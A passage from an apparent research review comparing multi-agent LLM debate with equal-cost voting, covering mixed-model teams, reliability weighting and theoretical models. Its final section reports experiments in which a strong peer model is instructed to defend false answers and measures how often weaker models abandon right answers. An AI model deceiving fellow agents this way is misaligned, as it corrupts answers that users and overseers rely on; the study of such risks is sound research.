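| MATH-500 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

On three of the five benchmarks, not knowing whom to trust hurt the team's performance more than failing to act on that knowledge. Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is the main bottleneck in general, but their support for this therefore comes mostly from the survival exercises. A single sentence calling one agent the relative expert was enough to produce the gains of 7 points on GPQA and 12 points on MATH-500.

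Pappu and colleagues did not test a realistic hint, which would name the model that did best on earlier questions in the same subject. Such a hint would be less reliable than the answer key, and a team that always followed it would do no better than a router that sends each question to the model it names.

### Small models in varied mixtures

Wynn and colleagues formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. Each team answered 100 questions per test in each of five runs, and the agents revised their answers twice. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each team's vote before and after discussion. The first row shows GPT-4o-mini answering alone.

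| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o-mini alone* | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
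| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Discussion lowered the accuracy of the vote in 15 of these 21 cases and raised it in six. Only one team, with two GPTs and a Llama on GSM8K, scored higher than its best member, and its lead of 1.4 points is within the margin of error. The team with one of each model on MMLU gained the most from discussion but still finished 19 points below GPT-4o-mini.

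Some of the changes may be partly due to how the program settled ties. Mistral alone solved 34.2% of the GSM8K problems, so at least one of two Mistrals should be right on no more than about 68% of them. A team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals needs at least one correct Mistral for a correct majority, yet its opening vote scored 90.2%. When all three answers differed, the program apparently often took GPT-4o-mini's. Discussion makes such ties rarer by bringing agents into agreement, so part of the recorded harm could be the loss of a favorable tie-break.

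The gain on MMLU also starts from an odd figure. Replacing a Mistral with the much better Llama should improve a team, but the team with one of each model scored 57.8% in the opening vote, eight points lower than the team with one GPT and two Mistrals (65.8%). After discussion, the teams were in the expected order, with 63.4% for the team with one of each model and 58.8% for the other. These doubts affect the size of the changes caused by discussion more than the comparison with the best member, because most of the gaps to GPT-4o-mini are wide.

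Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximize their total payoff. The agents still abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often.

Other experiments with open models mostly gave similar results. In *The Cost of Consensus*, teams of ten agents, five from each of two models, did worse than ten copies of the better model in six of eight comparisons. On a harder version of GSM8K, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% after debate, while the Qwen agents alone scored 58.8%. The pattern was similar when each agent revised its own answer without reading the others', which means that much of the loss came from giving half the votes to a weaker model. The test used 100 questions per task and a single run.

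Fortuna and Bertalanič searched for the best mixed team by trying all 56 ways of choosing five models from the eight strongest in their study. They selected a team on half of the questions and tested its vote on the other half. The team scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member but below its strongest, GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 86.8%. The result was the same in all ten random splits of the questions. The chosen team included a model with 3 billion parameters that scored only 32% alone, so giving every member an equal vote was bound to lower the team's score.

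Teams without a dominant member have a better chance of matching their best member. Ferreira and colleagues found 19 cases in which teams of weak and middling models beat their best member's solo accuracy by at least ten points on knowledge tests, although simple votes among the same models did at least as well. When the members are about equally good, the team loses little by consulting all of them, and their different errors can cancel out.

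### Letting agents opt out

A natural reply to these results is that open discussion with equal votes is a crude way to run a team. Pappu and colleagues tested a modest improvement, in which an agent could stay silent in any round if it had nothing to add. They also ran the standard debate procedure of Du and colleagues. Neither method named an expert in the runs below:

| Benchmark | Open discussion | Standard debate | Opt-out | Best member |
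|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| HLE | 28.0 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The large failure on MATH-500 nearly disappears, which suggests that the form of the discussion partly caused it. But SimpleQA scores get worse, perhaps because reasoning does little to help recall an isolated fact. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the opt-out teams scored 62.8%, open discussion 60.8% and the best members 63.8%. With so few questions, the one-point gap between the opt-out teams and their best members is too small to be meaningful. Permission to stay silent seems to prevent some losses, but it doesn't reliably put a team ahead of its best member.

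How a system forms its final answer may matter more. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared picking one agent's response with blending all of them. The blended responses lost to a single model's response more than 80% of the time, while picking one did far better. Blending resembles the compromises in the survival exercises because it keeps part of every contribution, good or bad.

### Weighting members by their reliability

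*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to work out which models to trust without an answer key. It handles questions that combine text and images, and divides the work among three roles. Solvers propose answers with their reasoning. Reflectors check each answer and give it a weight of 0 for wrong, 1 for unsure or 2 for right. An orchestrator, which is also a language model, summarizes the criticism and sends each solver questions to consider in the next round. A model can be both a solver and a reflector.

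The system then estimates how reliable each member is, using an extension of the Dawid–Skene method, which statisticians devised for combining the judgments of fallible observers. The method begins with a provisional guess at the right answers. From these it estimates how often each member makes each kind of mistake, uses these error rates to improve its guess at the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. A member that often disagrees with the emerging consensus loses influence. In *WISE*, the method covers the reflectors' errors as well as the solvers'. After $k$ rounds, the score of an answer $a$ is

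$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_{\ell:\,r_i^{\ell}=a}\frac{\ell}{k(k+1)}\,\tilde w_{ij}^{\,\ell},$$

where $r_i^{\ell}$ is the answer of solver $i$ in round $\ell$ and $\tilde w_{ij}^{\,\ell}$ is the corrected weight that reflector $j$ gives it. Later rounds count for more, and the answer with the highest score wins.

Mixed teams beat their best member by 4.9 points on SMART-840, a set of problems from children's mathematics contests, and by 2.8 points on VisualPuzzles. On SMART-840, a team of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 scored 68.1%, while GPT-4.1, its best member, scored 63.2% when it voted over several of its own answers. The same three models scored 62.0% with RECONCILE, an earlier debate method that asks models to state their confidence. On VisualPuzzles, a different team scored 59.8%, and its best member, o4-mini, scored 57.0%.

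Most of that lead depended on the weighting. When Cherian and colleagues took an ordinary majority vote over the same discussions, the team scored 63.9% on SMART-840 and 57.3% on VisualPuzzles, matching its best member on both. So the discussion often contained the right answer, but the system needed the reliability estimates to pick it out. This agrees with the benchmark results of Pappu and colleagues, in which teams gained a lot from learning which members to trust.

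It is less certain that the gain requires different models. Cherian and colleagues report no SMART-840 result for a *WISE* team of only GPT-4.1 agents, so the roles and weights might have improved GPT-4.1 without help from other models. They did run that control on SMART-840++, a set of newly generated variants of the same kind of problem. A team of GPT-4.1 agents scored 18.2%, a team of Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents scored 17.5%, and a team of both scored 26.9%. This is the cleanest case of a mixed team beating single-model teams that use the same procedure. But SMART-840 problems have five answer options, and if the variants do too, random guessing would score 20%. The single-model teams would then have done no better than chance, and the mixed team's gain might not carry over to problems the models can solve on their own.

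The method estimates members' error rates from a batch of questions, so it can't assess a team from a single question. It also assumes that members err independently, given the right answer. If several models share a mistake, their agreement raises their estimated reliability and may lower that of a model that is right. With three models acting as both solvers and reflectors, the method needs up to 15 calls per round, though strong teams finished in fewer than 1.5 rounds on average.

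Some tasks may be better suited to sharing work in progress than finished answers. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes agents that research long questions on the web and store their notes in a shared memory. In a team of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, every model, including the strongest, scored well above its solo result, and the weaker ones gained more than ten points. When one agent finds a useful web page, the others can easily check and use it, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging a rival answer. Four agents can also search more widely than one, and the comparison with a single agent does not separate that advantage from the benefit of mixing models.

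## Whether discussion adds anything to an equal-cost vote

A mixed team can outperform every one of its members without any discussion. If three models each answer 70% of questions correctly and make independent errors, at least two of them will be right on 78.4% of the questions, so a majority vote scores more than eight points higher than any one model.

Adding more answers can make a vote more accurate even without discussion. Suppose each answer to a question independently has a 60% chance of being right, and all the wrong answers are the same. A majority vote is then right 64.8% of the time with three answers and 73.3% with nine. Comparing a team's final vote only with its opening answers therefore can't show that discussion caused the gain, because extra attempts might have produced it anyway.

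An equal-cost vote by the same models controls for both effects, but most of the evidence for mixed teams comes from studies that used other controls.

### The case for mixing models

*Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks* (Hegazy, 2024) reported one of the largest gains. Gemini-Pro, Mixtral and PaLM 2-M scored 78%, 70% and 64% alone on GSM8K. They then debated for four rounds, and after each round another copy of Gemini-Pro summarized the answers for the debaters to read. The team reached 91%, while three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82% under the same procedure. Mixed teams of much smaller models also improved, by 17 points for models with 7 billion parameters and by 10 points for models with about 2 billion.

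The comparison with the three copies shows that extra rounds alone don't explain the 91%, so mixing models contributed something. But Hegazy did not test a vote over the mixed team's answers. If the three models' errors were independent, a vote over one answer from each would score between 79% and 88%, depending on how often the wrong answers matched and how the program settled ties. The debaters wrote at least twelve answers per question, and a vote over twelve would probably score higher. Pooling the answers might therefore explain much or even all of the gain without discussion.

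Results like this support the argument that debate gives disappointing results only when all the agents are copies of one model, and that mixing models fixes this. According to Ferreira and colleagues, mixing models is the explanation for debate's gains with the most consistent support in earlier work.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR-MAD*, make a more careful case. In their system, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus debate only when their opening answers disagree. A debate lasts up to three rounds and stops early if all three models agree. The final vote ignores any response worded very differently from the others. The results suggest that the models debated whenever they were not unanimous. Niu and Zhang describe agreement between two of the three models as enough to skip the debate, but two-thirds is slightly below their threshold of 0.67.

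The table shows percentage accuracy on 200 questions from each test. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest MATH problems. The last two rows cover only the questions that the models debated, and the opening vote's accuracy on them is calculated from the other published figures.

| | MATH Level 5 | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over three opening answers | 50.5 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
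| Mixed team, debate on every question | 63.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| *ARMOR-MAD* | 65.5 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 81.5 |
| Share of questions debated | 83.0 | 10.5 | 25.0 | 59.5 |
| Opening vote on debated questions | 42 | 38 | 64 | 55 |
| *ARMOR-MAD* on debated questions | 60 | 71 | 74 | 71 |

Debating every question lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, where the models mostly agreed from the start. When they agreed, they were right 91% to 99% of the time, so discussion could fix few wrong answers and might change some right ones. On the questions where they disagreed, the system did much better than the opening vote on all four tests. Debating only when the models disagree is better than debating every question, and it takes less computation.

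Whether debate beats more voting is less clear. A debated question could use twelve answers, while the vote used three. Each response was also limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off many opening solutions to the hardest MATH problems, and a debate gave the models another chance to finish. Niu and Zhang give no solo scores for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Plus, so the team may simply have learned to follow its best member. They also tested a method without debate, in which one model reads several drafts and writes a final answer, and it scored only one to five points below *ARMOR-MAD*.

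Li and colleagues' mixed teams mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model teams. Under the standard debate procedure, the study found no advantage from mixing models. Mixed teams averaged 72.9% on three text-only tests, the same as the best single-model teams. On three tests with images, mixed teams averaged 61.9% and the best single-model teams averaged 62.6%.

Their results for single-model teams are more encouraging. On text, debate beat a vote over five answers by only about 0.6 points, averaged over five models. But on two sets of visual reasoning problems, it scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points. The debating teams wrote at least six answers, so these were not equal-cost comparisons, though a few more votes would probably not close a gap of that size. Discussion may be more useful when agents can draw each other's attention to details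 in an image.

These are the controls that each study reports:

| Study | One model alone | Copies of one model debating | Vote over a mixed team's opening answers | Equal-cost mixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegazy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Niu and Zhang | GPT-4o-mini only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An equal-cost test of 150 mixed teams

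Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models from eleven companies, most of them with between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. They used 100 questions each from an arithmetic test, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Discussion and voting improved single-model teams by almost the same amount. On MMLU, for example, the models averaged 69.9% alone, 76.5% after a debate and 76.8% with a vote over nine answers. On CommonsenseQA, the vote was 2.3 points ahead of debate.

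For the mixed teams, they drew on the 19 models available at the time and formed 150 teams. (The paper's total of 230 seems to include the 80 control votes for the main group.) In the main group, each team had three different models. Other teams had two models, one of them running on two agents, or four models and five agents. Here a positive difference favors debate:

| Team | Number of teams | Debate | Equal-cost vote | Difference (points) |
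|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 |
| Two models, stronger one duplicated | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one duplicated | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest one duplicated | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest one duplicated | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 |

Debate's deficit of 1.04 points is small, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a second set of questions gave a deficit of 0.93. Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons between a three-model team and its vote, and the median difference was zero. The four-model teams tied with their votes. Debate had a statistically significant advantage in only one of the 20 combinations of team type and test, and one such result in 20 could easily be luck. That advantage was 2.8 points on MMLU, for four-model teams with the weakest model duplicated.

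Weighted voting did better than simple majority voting. When Ferreira and colleagues gave more weight to the models that had scored higher alone, the vote's lead over the three-model debates grew to 1.35 points. The lead grew by the same amount on the second set of questions, which they had not used to set the weights.

Members' own accuracy mattered far more than whether they debated or voted. Three-model teams scored 93.7% if all their members were strong and 75.6% if all were weak. Debate did significantly better than the vote only for all-strong teams, by 0.44 points, while teams with one middling and two weak members scored 2.87 points lower with debate than with the vote. This may mean that stronger models use discussion better, but 0.44 points is a small gain for a procedure that uses more than three times as many tokens.

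*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compares debate and voting on open models under a shared budget. It finds a slight average advantage for debate, whose many wins are mostly offset by losses. Whether debate is slightly better or slightly worse than voting on average probably depends on the models and the tests. Neither study supports a large effect.

### Where the corrections go

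Discussion changed agents' answers, even though it tied with voting. Mixed teams whose majority was wrong at round 0 ended up right in 63.7% of cases, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. Across all teams, agents changed from wrong to right on 7.6% of occasions and from right to wrong on 4.0%.

The difference between 63.7% and 42.9% partly reflects which majorities are wrong. If two of three copies of a model fail on a question, the question is probably hard for that model, and the third copy may have succeeded by luck. In a mixed team, the one member that succeeds may be a stronger model that can solve the problem reliably and explain the solution so that its teammates can learn from it.

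Voting over nine answers also corrects many wrong majorities, because a two-to-one majority among three answers often arises by chance and six more answers can reverse it. The larger vote also keeps most of the correct majorities that discussion sometimes overturns. A team can therefore correct many of its own errors through discussion and still be only as accurate as the vote.

Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, the average accuracy of the vote was 84.6% before any discussion, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two to four. The all-weak teams gained most, rising from 61.5% to 74.2% after one exchange before declining. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy across all teams was highest after one exchange. If models are to deliberate at all, one exchange is therefore usually enough.

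Voting also explains the gains in the 19 cases, mentioned earlier, in which teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by an average of 13.5 points, and the equal-cost vote by 16.4. In another 22 cases only the vote beat the best member by at least ten points, and in four only the debate did. A user with access to several small models should therefore use them together, but does not need to have them debate.

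### Errors that favor one side of the comparison

A technical fault can create differences of one or two points. In a debate, each prompt contains the other agents' previous responses, so long answers can fill a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The model then returns an empty answer, which the program marks as wrong. Ferreira and colleagues had this problem with five of their models. After they enlarged the windows and repeated the affected runs, debate's deficit against voting in single-model teams fell from 1.84 points to 0.06.

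On GPQA Diamond, the error favored debate. Eight reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and many of their independent answers ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In the debates, later responses could build on what other agents had worked out, so they finished sooner. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit but trailed by 0.6 points when the limit was ten times higher. The 1,024-token limit in *ARMOR-MAD* could have had the same effect, especially on the hardest mathematics problems.

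The marking program can matter even more. *Debate or Vote* compares two ways of extracting answers on GSM8K. With a program from earlier research, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When each agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format, both scores rose and voting led debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### A model in which discussion is neutral

*Debate or Vote* also offers a theory of why discussion adds so little. In it, each agent gives every possible answer a weight. An agent's weights sum to $A$, and the correct answer's share of that sum is $p$. The agent picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights, so it is right with probability $p$. It then reads $n$ answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

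Let $\bar p$ be the average chance of being right among the agents whose answers it reads. On average, $n\bar p$ of those answers are correct. The agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{Ap+n\bar p}{A+n}=p+\frac{n(\bar p-p)}{A+n}.$$

Liu and colleagues later added the term, described earlier, for an agent's own criticism. Without it, copies of one model that all read one another have $\bar p=p$, and the last term is zero. A single discussion may drift toward or away from the truth, but each agent's expected accuracy stays at its round 0 value, which makes the process a martingale. The rule does not depend on whether an answer is right, so repeated discussion can only spread the opening answers among the agents. If right answers added more weight than wrong ones, expected accuracy would rise with every round.

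An experiment in the same paper shows how much such a bias could achieve. Teams of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.8% on seven tests after a five-round debate. When the program used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, they averaged 82.9%. A practical substitute, which made each agent adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, raised the average from 70.8% to 75.8%. That was still below the 76.9% from a simple vote over the five opening answers.

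The evidence that discussion neither helps nor harms accuracy is weaker. Discussion sometimes did harm. Over five recorded rounds, the average accuracy of the individual Qwen agents fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The vote's lead also depends on the choice of tests. With Qwen, the vote over opening answers beat a two-round debate by about three points on average. Without the 100 arithmetic questions, the two methods tied with Qwen, but the vote stayed ahead with Llama.

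### What a more capable peer changes

A more capable peer breaks the assumption that $\bar p=p$. Suppose a strong agent has a 90% chance of answering some question correctly and two weak agents have a 60% chance, so the average is 70%. Each agent's weights add up to ten, and each agent reads all three answers. The formula gives

$$\text{weak: }\frac{6+2.1}{13}\approx 62.3\%,\qquad \text{strong: }\frac{9+2.1}{13}\approx 85.4\%.$$

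Each weak agent gains 2.3 points and the strong agent loses 4.6, so the average is still 70%. *Debate or Vote* proves that in mixed teams where all agents read one another and have equal total weights, discussion can change individual members' expected accuracy but not the team's average.

The result no longer holds if the strong agent is harder to move. If its weights add up to 30 instead of 10, it falls only to 88.2% and the team's average rises to 70.9%. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which firmness helped when only the strong model had it. The average also rises if agents follow right answers more readily than wrong ones, as most receivers did in the experiments on individual gains. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the same framework and argues that discussion can move toward the truth if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence is a sign of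 accuracy.

Discussion can make a vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because it makes their errors more alike and a vote depends on those errors being different. In the example, the three opening answers are independent, and a majority vote on them is right 79.2% of the time. If discussion brings all three agents to the same answer and leaves their average accuracy at 70%, the vote is right only 70% of the time, since three identical answers contain no more information than one.

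### Convergence on the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In their theory, a model first infers an underlying idea, such as an interpretation of the question, and then writes a response that fits it. When the model reads its peers' responses, it multiplies their individual probabilities under each idea, so it favors ideas that make all the responses likely.

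If a response is twice as likely under one interpretation as under another, multiplying the likelihood ratios for five such responses favors the first interpretation by 32 to one. That is reasonable if the responses are independent evidence. But it is a serious mistake if they come from five copies of one model with the same blind spot, because the fourth and fifth responses add almost no evidence to the first.

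Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round will change their leading interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that enough similar responses can outweigh everything else in the prompt, including the question, and that the agents' average accuracy falls as more of them share a misconception. The first two results apply to very large groups, so they describe a tendency that three agents need not follow. In practice, shared errors seem to be the main problem. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a right answer appeared during the debate but did not become the final one.

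If discussion only leads a team to the answer most members already favored, it gives the same result as a vote but uses more compute. A team of different models may avoid this if its members have different misconceptions, but their wrong answers will then differ too, which also helps a vote.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the two theories together. It finds that a response closely matching the true underlying idea raises expected accuracy in the next round. This increase is relative to a discussion without such a response, so the result does not show that accuracy ends up higher than it was before the discussion, or higher than a vote would achieve. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debates gain more when the opening proposals include a right answer more often. A better model could help a team by supplying those proposals, but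 it would supply them to an equal-cost vote as well.

### How a receiver can gain when the team does not

Earlier experiments found that a weak model can become much more accurate after reading a strong model's output, but this may not change the team's answer. Suppose a team has one strong model and two weak ones. On 30 of 100 questions, the strong model and one weak model are right at round 0 and the other weak model is wrong. Each weak model is the wrong one on 15 of these questions. If both correct all their mistakes on these questions after discussion, each gains 15 percentage points, but the team's vote is no more accurate because the right answer already had a two-to-one majority on all 30.

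Discussion can improve the vote only by turning a correct minority into a majority. In a team of three, this happens when one member starts with the right answer and keeps it, and at least one other switches to it. An equal-cost vote can also get some of these questions right, since a model that failed once may succeed on its next two attempts. Discussion has an advantage only where the weaker models would keep failing on their own but can recognize a good solution.

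The team with GPT-5 probably met that condition on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score of its vote doubled after discussion. GPT-5 supplied only one answer in four and its teammates were far weaker, so collecting more answers in the same proportions would probably not have raised the score as much. Discussion therefore very likely beat an equal-cost mixed vote. But the team did no better than GPT-5 alone, so for a team like this the fairer comparison is with several answers from the best model.

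### Stronger models and longer answers

The equal-cost results come mainly from small open models on questions with short answers. *Debate or Vote* also tests three copies of GPT-4 on four tasks. One exchange changed the accuracy of the vote by between −1.0 and +0.7 points, even though the debate used twice as many answers as the vote. But GPT-4 is well behind current models, and it scored above 99% on one task. A useful test of today's strongest models would need harder problems, and enough of them to detect a difference of one or two points.

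Voting is harder to apply to longer work, because a program cannot count votes among nine different essays. Ferreira and colleagues tried something close to a vote with short biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three judge models that took no part in the debates checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims they could verify, 54.6% were correct when a model wrote alone, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% when nine independent biographies were pooled. The last figure describes claims collected from nine texts rather than one usable biography, and part of its lead comes from how the scoring pools them. In *Debate or Vote*, discussion also left the quality of news summaries almost unchanged, though that test covered only 30 articles.

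For such work, the natural equivalent of an equal-cost vote is to have the same models write as many drafts as a discussion would produce and then choose one. If the drafts are computer code, a program can run tests on each. Reports and plans need a judge, and if the judge is a language model, the comparison measures that model's judgment as well as the value of discussion. Deliberation might do better here than on multiple-choice questions because agents can combine the good parts of several drafts, whereas a vote can only pick one, though the compromises in the survival exercises showed that agents can also combine the bad parts.

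## When the stronger model is wrong or dishonest

A weaker model that follows a stronger one benefits only when the stronger one is right. The stronger model may be honestly mistaken, or it may be following instructions to defend a false answer. In other systems, the weaker model stays out of the discussion and judges between capable advocates, one of which argues for a false answer. These cases differ in how often the weaker model sees an argument for a false answer and whether anyone rebuts it.

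### Honest mistakes

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam and colleagues recorded how often receivers gave up a right answer in the first exchange. The table shows this rate for receivers grouped with copies of themselves, with a peer that was honestly mistaken, and with the same peer instructed to defend a false answer.

| Receiver and peer | Own copies | Peer honestly mistaken | Peer defending a false answer |
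|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, Qwen-7B | 0.7% | 84.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-1B, Gemma-2B | 18.4% | 41.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B | 8.8% | 34.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-7B, Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 31.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-7B, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1% | 31.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 8.8% | 0.0% | 30.9% |

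In seven of the eight pairs, the receiver was more likely to abandon a right answer after a peer's honest mistake than after a deliberate falsehood. The exception, Llama-70B, rests on only about 30 cases of an honest mistake. Honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where the receiver's own answer may be a lucky guess. Deliberate falsehoods also occur on easy questions, where the receiver can often see the error. The difference therefore doesn't mean that models argue better for errors they believe.

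Honest mistakes do less damage overall because they are rarer. In the exchange between Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS, they lowered Qwen's accuracy by only about 0.6 points, a small fraction of what it gained from GPT-OSS's right answers. A dishonest peer gives no right answers to offset the ones it turns wrong.

### A strong peer that defends false answers

The group's earlier study, *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tests how much a strong peer's dishonesty affects its teammates. Nilayam and colleagues compared three teams on the hard MATH problems. One team was three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. In the other two, GPT-OSS-120B replaced one Llama, answering honestly in one team and defending a false answer in the other. The table shows the Llamas' revisions in the first exchange and their accuracy over the whole discussion. A revision counts as harmful if the new answer is wrong.

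| | Three Llamas | With honest GPT-OSS | With dishonest GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llamas changed their answer | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Changed to a right answer | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| Harmful share of all changes | 89% | 35% | 90% |
| Accuracy, round 0 | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy, last round | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

With a third Llama in the group, 89% of the Llamas' revisions were harmful. Replacing it with an honest GPT-OSS lowered that share to 35%, while with a dishonest GPT-OSS it was 90%. But the Llamas changed their answers more than three times as often with the dishonest GPT-OSS as with a third Llama, and their accuracy fell by half. More than half of that fall came after the first exchange.

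Nilayam and colleagues report these results for "honest slots", the places in the team that honest models occupy. These slots evidently exclude GPT-OSS even when it was honest, so its score doesn't inflate the Llamas' gain. Accuracy at round 0 was about 44% in all three teams, and counting GPT-OSS, which scores about 80% on these problems, would have raised it to about 56%.

The harmful share has two other weaknesses. It counts a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful, although such a change does not lower accuracy. With the dishonest peer, the Llamas' accuracy fell by 9.5 points in the first exchange while they corrected 4.4% of their answers, so they lost right answers about 14% of the time. Most of the remaining 26 points must be moves between wrong answers. The measure also leaves out revisions in which a program could not read the old or the new answer. The published counts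 imply that it covers about 60% of the possible cases in the team of three Llamas and 89% in the honest mixed team, so the baseline harmful share, also 89%, is less reliable than it appears.

### The break-even probability of dishonesty

Someone who adds an outside model to a team may not know whether it is honest. Let $q$ be the probability that it is dishonest, $G$ the fall in the harmful share if it is honest, and $H$ the rise if it is dishonest. Adding the model lowers the expected harmful share when

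$$(1-q)\,G-q\,H>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q<\frac{G}{G+H}.$$

For the Llama team, $G$ is 53.9 points and $H$ is 0.9, so the break-even probability is 53.9/54.8, or 98.4%. Taken literally, this result implies that one should add a strong model to this team even if the model is 98% likely to be lying.

That advice would be terrible, and the error comes from $H$. The harmful share started at 89.1%, so it could rise by at most 10.9 points. Even if every revision had been harmful, the break-even probability would still have been 83%. The share also doesn't account for the number of revisions, so $H$ doesn't reflect the near quadrupling of changes to wrong answers.

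Accuracy gives a more useful threshold. The table below applies the same formula to the change in the weaker models' accuracy by the last round, again compared with a team of copies.

| Weaker models and peer | Gain if honest (points) | Loss if dishonest (points) | Break-even, harmful share | Break-even, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | 29.8 | 19.4 | 98.4% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B | 6.5 | 1.0 | 87.6% | 87% |
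| Llama-1B, Gemma-2B | 2.9 | 7.3 | 76.5% | 28% |

The threshold hardly changes for GPT-4.1, which a dishonest peer barely harmed, but it drops sharply for both Llama teams. Llama-1B gains so little from an honest Gemma-2B that even a modest risk of dishonesty outweighs the benefit.

Both versions count the harm of a spoiled answer as equal to the benefit of a corrected one. Nilayam and colleagues note that the threshold is lower for anyone who gives more weight to new errors. If the harm is three times the benefit, the accuracy threshold for the Llama-70B team falls from 61% to 34%.

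### What a dishonest peer costs the receiver

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* repeats the comparison over more pairs of models. Across its nine main directions, receivers with a dishonest peer corrected wrong answers 15.3 points less often than receivers with an honest one, and abandoned right answers 7.7 points more often. After one exchange, receivers with a dishonest peer were on average 3.1 points less accurate than receivers grouped with copies of themselves.

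Almost all the harm came from dishonest peers that were better at the task than the receiver. They lowered the receivers' scores by 4.8 points on average, while weaker ones made no noticeable difference. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that the same capability gap makes a peer both useful and dangerous. This is plausible, but the individual results are uneven, and the receiver seems to matter at least as much as the gap. Llama-8B lost a quarter of its right answers to a dishonest Qwen-7B, which led it by less than five points, while Qwen-72B lost only 2.3% to GPT-OSS, which led it by almost fifteen.

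The comparison is cleaner when the receiver is the same model. Qwen-7B gave up 6.0% of its right answers in the first exchange with a dishonest GPT-OSS and 2.6% with a dishonest Gemma-3-12B, the weaker of the two. By the last round this difference had disappeared. Qwen finished 6.2 points below a team of its own copies with the dishonest GPT-OSS and, according to the published figures, about 7.9 points below with the dishonest Gemma, even though Gemma defended its false answer throughout on only 69% of the problems and GPT-OSS did so on nearly all of them.

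Compared with having honest peers, however, Qwen scored 27.6 points lower when GPT-OSS was dishonest and 19.0 points lower when Gemma was. In this experiment, Qwen missed out on larger gains when the more capable peer was dishonest, but that peer did not leave it worse off in the end.

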